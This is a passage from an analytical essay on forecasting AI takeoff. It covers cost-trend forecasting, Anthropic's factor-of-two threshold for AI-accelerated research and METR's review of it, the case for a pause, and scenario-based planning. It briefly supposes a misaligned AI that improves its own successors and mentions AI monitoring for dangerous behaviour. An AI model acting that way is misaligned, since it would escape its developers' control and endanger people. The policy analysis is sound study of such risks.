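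The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to good and bad years coming in runs, and chose a single correction for all 53 technologies to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. The corrected formula fitted well for forecasts three to 20 years ahead, and came close for forecasts one and two years ahead.

Realistic uncertainty ranges can be very wide. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a median forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to a little over $1. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

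Much more detailed models badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020, which nine teams had made with integrated assessment models. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent, but the actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 percent a year makes a system 23 percent cheaper, 6 percent makes it 46 percent cheaper and 15 percent makes it 80 percent cheaper.

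Way and colleagues think the likely cause was limits that modellers had set by judgement. Many models had a floor below which the cost of solar power could not fall, and a cap on how fast companies could build it. Without such limits, the models would have shown fossil fuels being replaced implausibly quickly. But actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. These limits all made solar power look more expensive, so averaging the nine teams' results would not have corrected the error.

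The modellers call these results projections and do not intend them as forecasts. Governments still use them to plan, though, and more accurate forecasts were possible at the time. A forecast published in 2010 used Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, and came far closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any of the detailed models did.

Way and colleagues use a version of Wright's law with error ranges. They tested it on past data but supplied the actual production figures for the later years, so the test did not show whether anyone could have predicted how much solar power people would build. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than extending the trend over time. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement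 is weak confirmation of either.

The good record of cost trends is also partly due to selection. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude it.

### What takeoff modellers could borrow

Takeoff modellers lack the advantages behind these results. Physics supports the link between emissions and warming, but there is no comparable theory of how research will change when AI does most of it. COVID-19 forecasters could check their forecasts against new outcomes from 50 states every week, and Farmer and Lafond could judge their solar panel forecast by their method's errors on dozens of other technologies. Takeoff modellers have no past takeoffs to learn from. The closest counterpart to a takeoff model's feedback loop is the climate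 damage function, since modellers fit both to small changes and then extend them to large ones.

Short-term forecasting would be the easiest feature for takeoff modellers to copy. The COVID-19 project asked every team the same questions in the same format and kept their answers for scoring. Takeoff modellers could do this every three months for time horizons, effective compute and the speed-up of coding. After two years, they would know which models beat a simple trend and how often the models' ranges had been too narrow.

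Takeoff modellers could also base their error ranges on past misses. By Alexander's comparison, effective compute grew nearly twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as Bio Anchors and Davidson's model had expected. A modeller applying this result would use a range from about half to about twice the central estimate of the growth rate. One miss is much weaker evidence than 6,391 forecasts, but it is a better basis for a range than a feeling that the range is wide enough.

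A sceptic of rapid takeoff who adds a bottleneck because rapid growth looks implausible may be repeating the energy modellers' mistake with solar power. The success of cost trends does not support adding an acceleration by judgement either, because Farmer and Lafond tested steady rates of improvement. They do mention studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that a steady rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

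Averaging over several models is worth trying if the models can fail in different ways. A useful ensemble might include a model built on the core growth equation, an economic model such as GATE and a plain extrapolation, all forecasting the same milestone. Several versions of the growth equation would share one mistake, as the nine solar teams did. Even a varied ensemble might do badly at the start of a takeoff, because the COVID-19 ensemble was least reliable when deaths began to rise or fall quickly.

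## Prediction and control in decisions

A takeoff model with accurate error ranges can still mislead an official about how much anyone can influence takeoff. Critics say such models make takeoff seem predictable and controllable.

### How a model suggests control

The websites for GATE and the AI Futures Model let visitors change a parameter and see how the predicted dates change, which can give the impression that someone controls every parameter. Some parameters of a takeoff model do describe choices, such as how much computation a company buys. Others are presented as the same kind of adjustable setting but describe facts nobody chooses, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find.

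Tadepalli calculates that regulators could rule out an explosion by lowering efficiency returns about 6 percent, but no regulator can set efficiency returns directly. A government could limit chips or license large training runs, but it would need a second model to work out how far either measure would lower the returns. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a particular investment or diplomatic policy. This is the right use for a model's parameters, as long as separate evidence links the policy to the parameter being changed.

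Arguments over a model's settings can also draw attention away from its assumptions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, partly because AI can gain some kinds of knowledge only through experiments on people or organisations, and societies will limit how fast these can go. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades. The group concludes that the real constraint is how much an AI learns from each example, and treats this as "a parameter to enter into the models". This is a good answer about driving, but a drug trial also takes years because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients, and a parameter for learning efficiency does not account for that wait.

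Explicit settings can expose assumptions too, as they did when Johnson reviewed the AI 2027 model.

The most serious worry is about plans that wait for a signal, such as a company's promise to act once AI speeds up its research by a stated amount. Such a plan helps only if someone notices the signal in time. Even the ideal observer in Li and colleagues' test had an average of less than two months left if each discovery doubled the quality of the software. Anthropic has a rule of this kind, which became relevant in 2026.

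### Anthropic's factor of two

The threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July. The company meets it if it builds an AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace at which the company's models improve.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the conditions for a doubling. One year has to bring as much progress as two years at the baseline, which is not the same as making researchers twice as productive. Anthropic has to compare its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The company need only "observe or expect"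 that these conditions are met.

The definition leaves room for disagreement, although Anthropic had clarified it in April after readers commented on it. METR's estimate of 1.9, for example, compares the current pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest pace without much help from AI was 10 percent higher, the same measurement would give only about 1.7 under the policy.

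In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely to be too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had calculated 1.97 from the private figures, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

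On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising the prospectus for its share sale. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that such a delay had already occurred. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that the company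 had crossed the threshold.

A late measurement matters more if the speed-up is growing quickly. METR's judgement about 15 July came out sixteen weeks later. Suppose a company's latest measurement is always four months old, and the speed-up doubles at a steady rate. The table shows the actual speed-up when the company measures a factor of 2, and the measurement at which the company would have to act to respond when the actual factor is 2.

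| The speed-up doubles every | Real speed-up when the company measures 2 | Measurement that should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 5.0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the company would have to act while its measurements still showed slower progress than normal, so it would have to forecast how fast the speed-up would grow. The words "or expect" in the policy allow this, but they also make the rule depend on the kind of forecast that critics distrust.

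The acceleration surprised specialists. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had expected little acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Measurement may also become less helpful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

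Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind Anthropic's announcement. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also kept forecasts for future models out of METR's public assessment.

### What the number achieved

The number made the rule easier to check. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for "dramatic" acceleration, METR could not have shown how close the August estimate was to the limit. The reports also helped. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind because the company disclosed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

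But the number was also falsely reassuring in August. "Less than a factor of 2" sounds like a safe distance from the limit, but the private estimate was too close to 2 for anyone to know whether the true value was above or below it. A public range of, say, 1.3 to 3 would have given readers a better idea of the situation.

The number also did not make the rule enforceable, because Anthropic does not have to stop or slow down if it crosses the threshold. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its safeguards more thoroughly. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two days after the announcement, Zinner found no mention of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

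One argument for this flexibility is that binding promises can commit a company to steps that turn out to be bad for safety, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum essay about an earlier revision of the policy, argues. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise argues for honesty about a company's constraints over commitments it will not keep, but cautions that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let outsiders see the evidence without the company's permission. The threshold also has no penalty or duty to act attached, and enforcement would require one of them.

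### The case for a pause

The AI Futures Project uses its November forecasts to argue for much stronger action. Lifland and colleagues say that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of leading AI systems. Ideally, they say, the whole industry would pause first, and an international agreement would follow.

They give two main reasons. The first is that companies are not on track to align such an AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned AI that improved its own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. The second is that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model too.

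Neither reason comes from a takeoff model. The argument for slowing down is that AI will arrive before people are ready for it, so it depends on both when AI arrives and when people will be ready. If alignment methods and security will not be good enough until 2032, AI would be five years too early in 2027 and two years too early in 2030, and either gap is a reason to slow down. People could also accept the 2027 forecast but oppose a pause because they think alignment is nearly solved, or reject the forecast but support a pause because they think alignment will take decades.

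Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar argument. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). At the time, METR was examining how much Anthropic itself had sped up.

The arrival date affects what kind of pause makes sense. Governments might take several years to negotiate a treaty. If the AI is a year away, companies would have to stop before a treaty is in place, which is the order the AI Futures Project proposes. If it is ten years away, governments could start with the treaty and avoid the losses from an early halt.

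But the date is also the least stable part of the argument. An official who relied on Lifland's August forecast might have planned to wait until 2028 to decide about a pause, which looked too late by November.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If a pause succeeded, the predicted AI would not arrive by the predicted date, and people might conclude that the danger had never been real. Something similar happened to the 1960 population forecast. A missed date would weaken the case for a pause less if supporters emphasized the gap in readiness more than the year 2027.

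### Plans for more than one future

Sarma and colleagues want officials to ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of asking when AI will reach human level. This is scenario analysis, which military planners already use. They plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They look for plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that they are not prepared for. Plans for the harder scenarios often help in easier ones too.

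One reason for this advice is the state of AI forecasting. Besides the lack of resolved forecasts, Sarma and colleagues found no continuous measurement of what AI can do and no independent validation of the most influential models. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because AI systems reach the top scores. In surveys, rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. People in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data.

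Scenarios have weaknesses too. Readers can mistake a vivid story for a prediction, as many did with *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues also want plans to include triggers for a rethink, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are as hard to define as Anthropic's threshold. For example, measured in workdays, AI already did about 76 percent of the work in OpenAI's research organisation in August, but an AI's workday may achieve much less than a researcher's.

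*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes a more mathematical approach called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan rather than an estimate of how likely an outcome is. They test the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan to handle those cases, and test it again. The goal is a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

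Analysts could use a takeoff model this way without trusting its probabilities. They might find that a safety plan fails mainly when ε is above 0.3 and the warning time is under six months. Officials would then know what to watch for and which part of the plan to strengthen. But the tests cannot reveal failures from causes the model leaves out.

Some decisions need no forecast at all. Imagine a government that is considering two separate measures:

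- A reporting rule would make AI companies disclose how much AI is speeding up their research. It costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of ordinary security failures in any future. If takeoff begins by 2035, the early warning prevents another $10 billion of damage.
- A one-year pause in 2027 costs $20 billion. It prevents $60 billion of damage, but only if takeoff would otherwise begin in 2027 or 2028.

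The table shows the net benefit of each measure compared with not adopting it.

| Takeoff would otherwise begin | Reporting rule | Pause in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 or 2028 | +$12 billion | +$40 billion |
| From 2029 to 2035 | +$12 billion | −$20 billion |
| After 2035 or never | +$2 billion | −$20 billion |

The government should adopt the reporting rule whatever it believes about takeoff. The pause is worthwhile on average only if the chance of takeoff in 2027 or 2028 is above one in three. People who agree on every figure in the table could therefore still disagree about the pause, and only a forecast of takeoff could resolve their disagreement.

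### Resilience and the modellers' answer

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Like the reporting rule, many of these would be useful whether takeoff came soon, late or never.

Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main defence against catastrophe, a strategy that relies on AI spreading slowly. They had examined about 50 machine-learning applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. One newer tool, for detecting sepsis in hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases. They conclude that safety concerns and regulation slow the use of AI in high-stakes work, however quickly the technology improves.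 If so, the date of a takeoff inside a laboratory matters much less.

The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In the group's scenario, AI also needs to spread to only a few places, mainly AI companies, governments and armed forces, to become dangerous.

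The reply is most convincing about AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own systems for research. It is less convincing about society as a whole. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has not handed over the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. However, resilience is a poor main defence against harm that is irreversible or spreads faster than people can respond, so a policy based on resilience also relies on a forecast of how quickly AI will cause harm.

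Modellers make the same point about the other alternatives, since someone has to choose the scenarios and decide how much weight to give each one. A common method in robust decision making is to compare regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice would have. In the example above, a government's largest possible regret is $20 billion if it pauses and $40 billion if it doesn't. If it wants to limit its worst regret, it should pause, whatever the probabilities are.

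Now suppose an adviser adds a future in which a foreign rival uses the pause to take the lead, at a cost of $70 billion. That becomes the worst regret from pausing, and under the same method the government should not pause. The decision therefore depends on whether the adviser's scenario is plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability. Sarma and colleagues partly accept this. They consider trends in computation and investment reliable enough to guide near-term action, and warn that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if human-level AI is only one to four years away.

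These methods need estimates too, but a precise estimate may not settle the choice. If a model puts the chance of takeoff in 2027 or 2028 at 34 percent, the pause looks barely worthwhile on average, but a reasonable change to the model's equations might give 20 percent or 50 percent.
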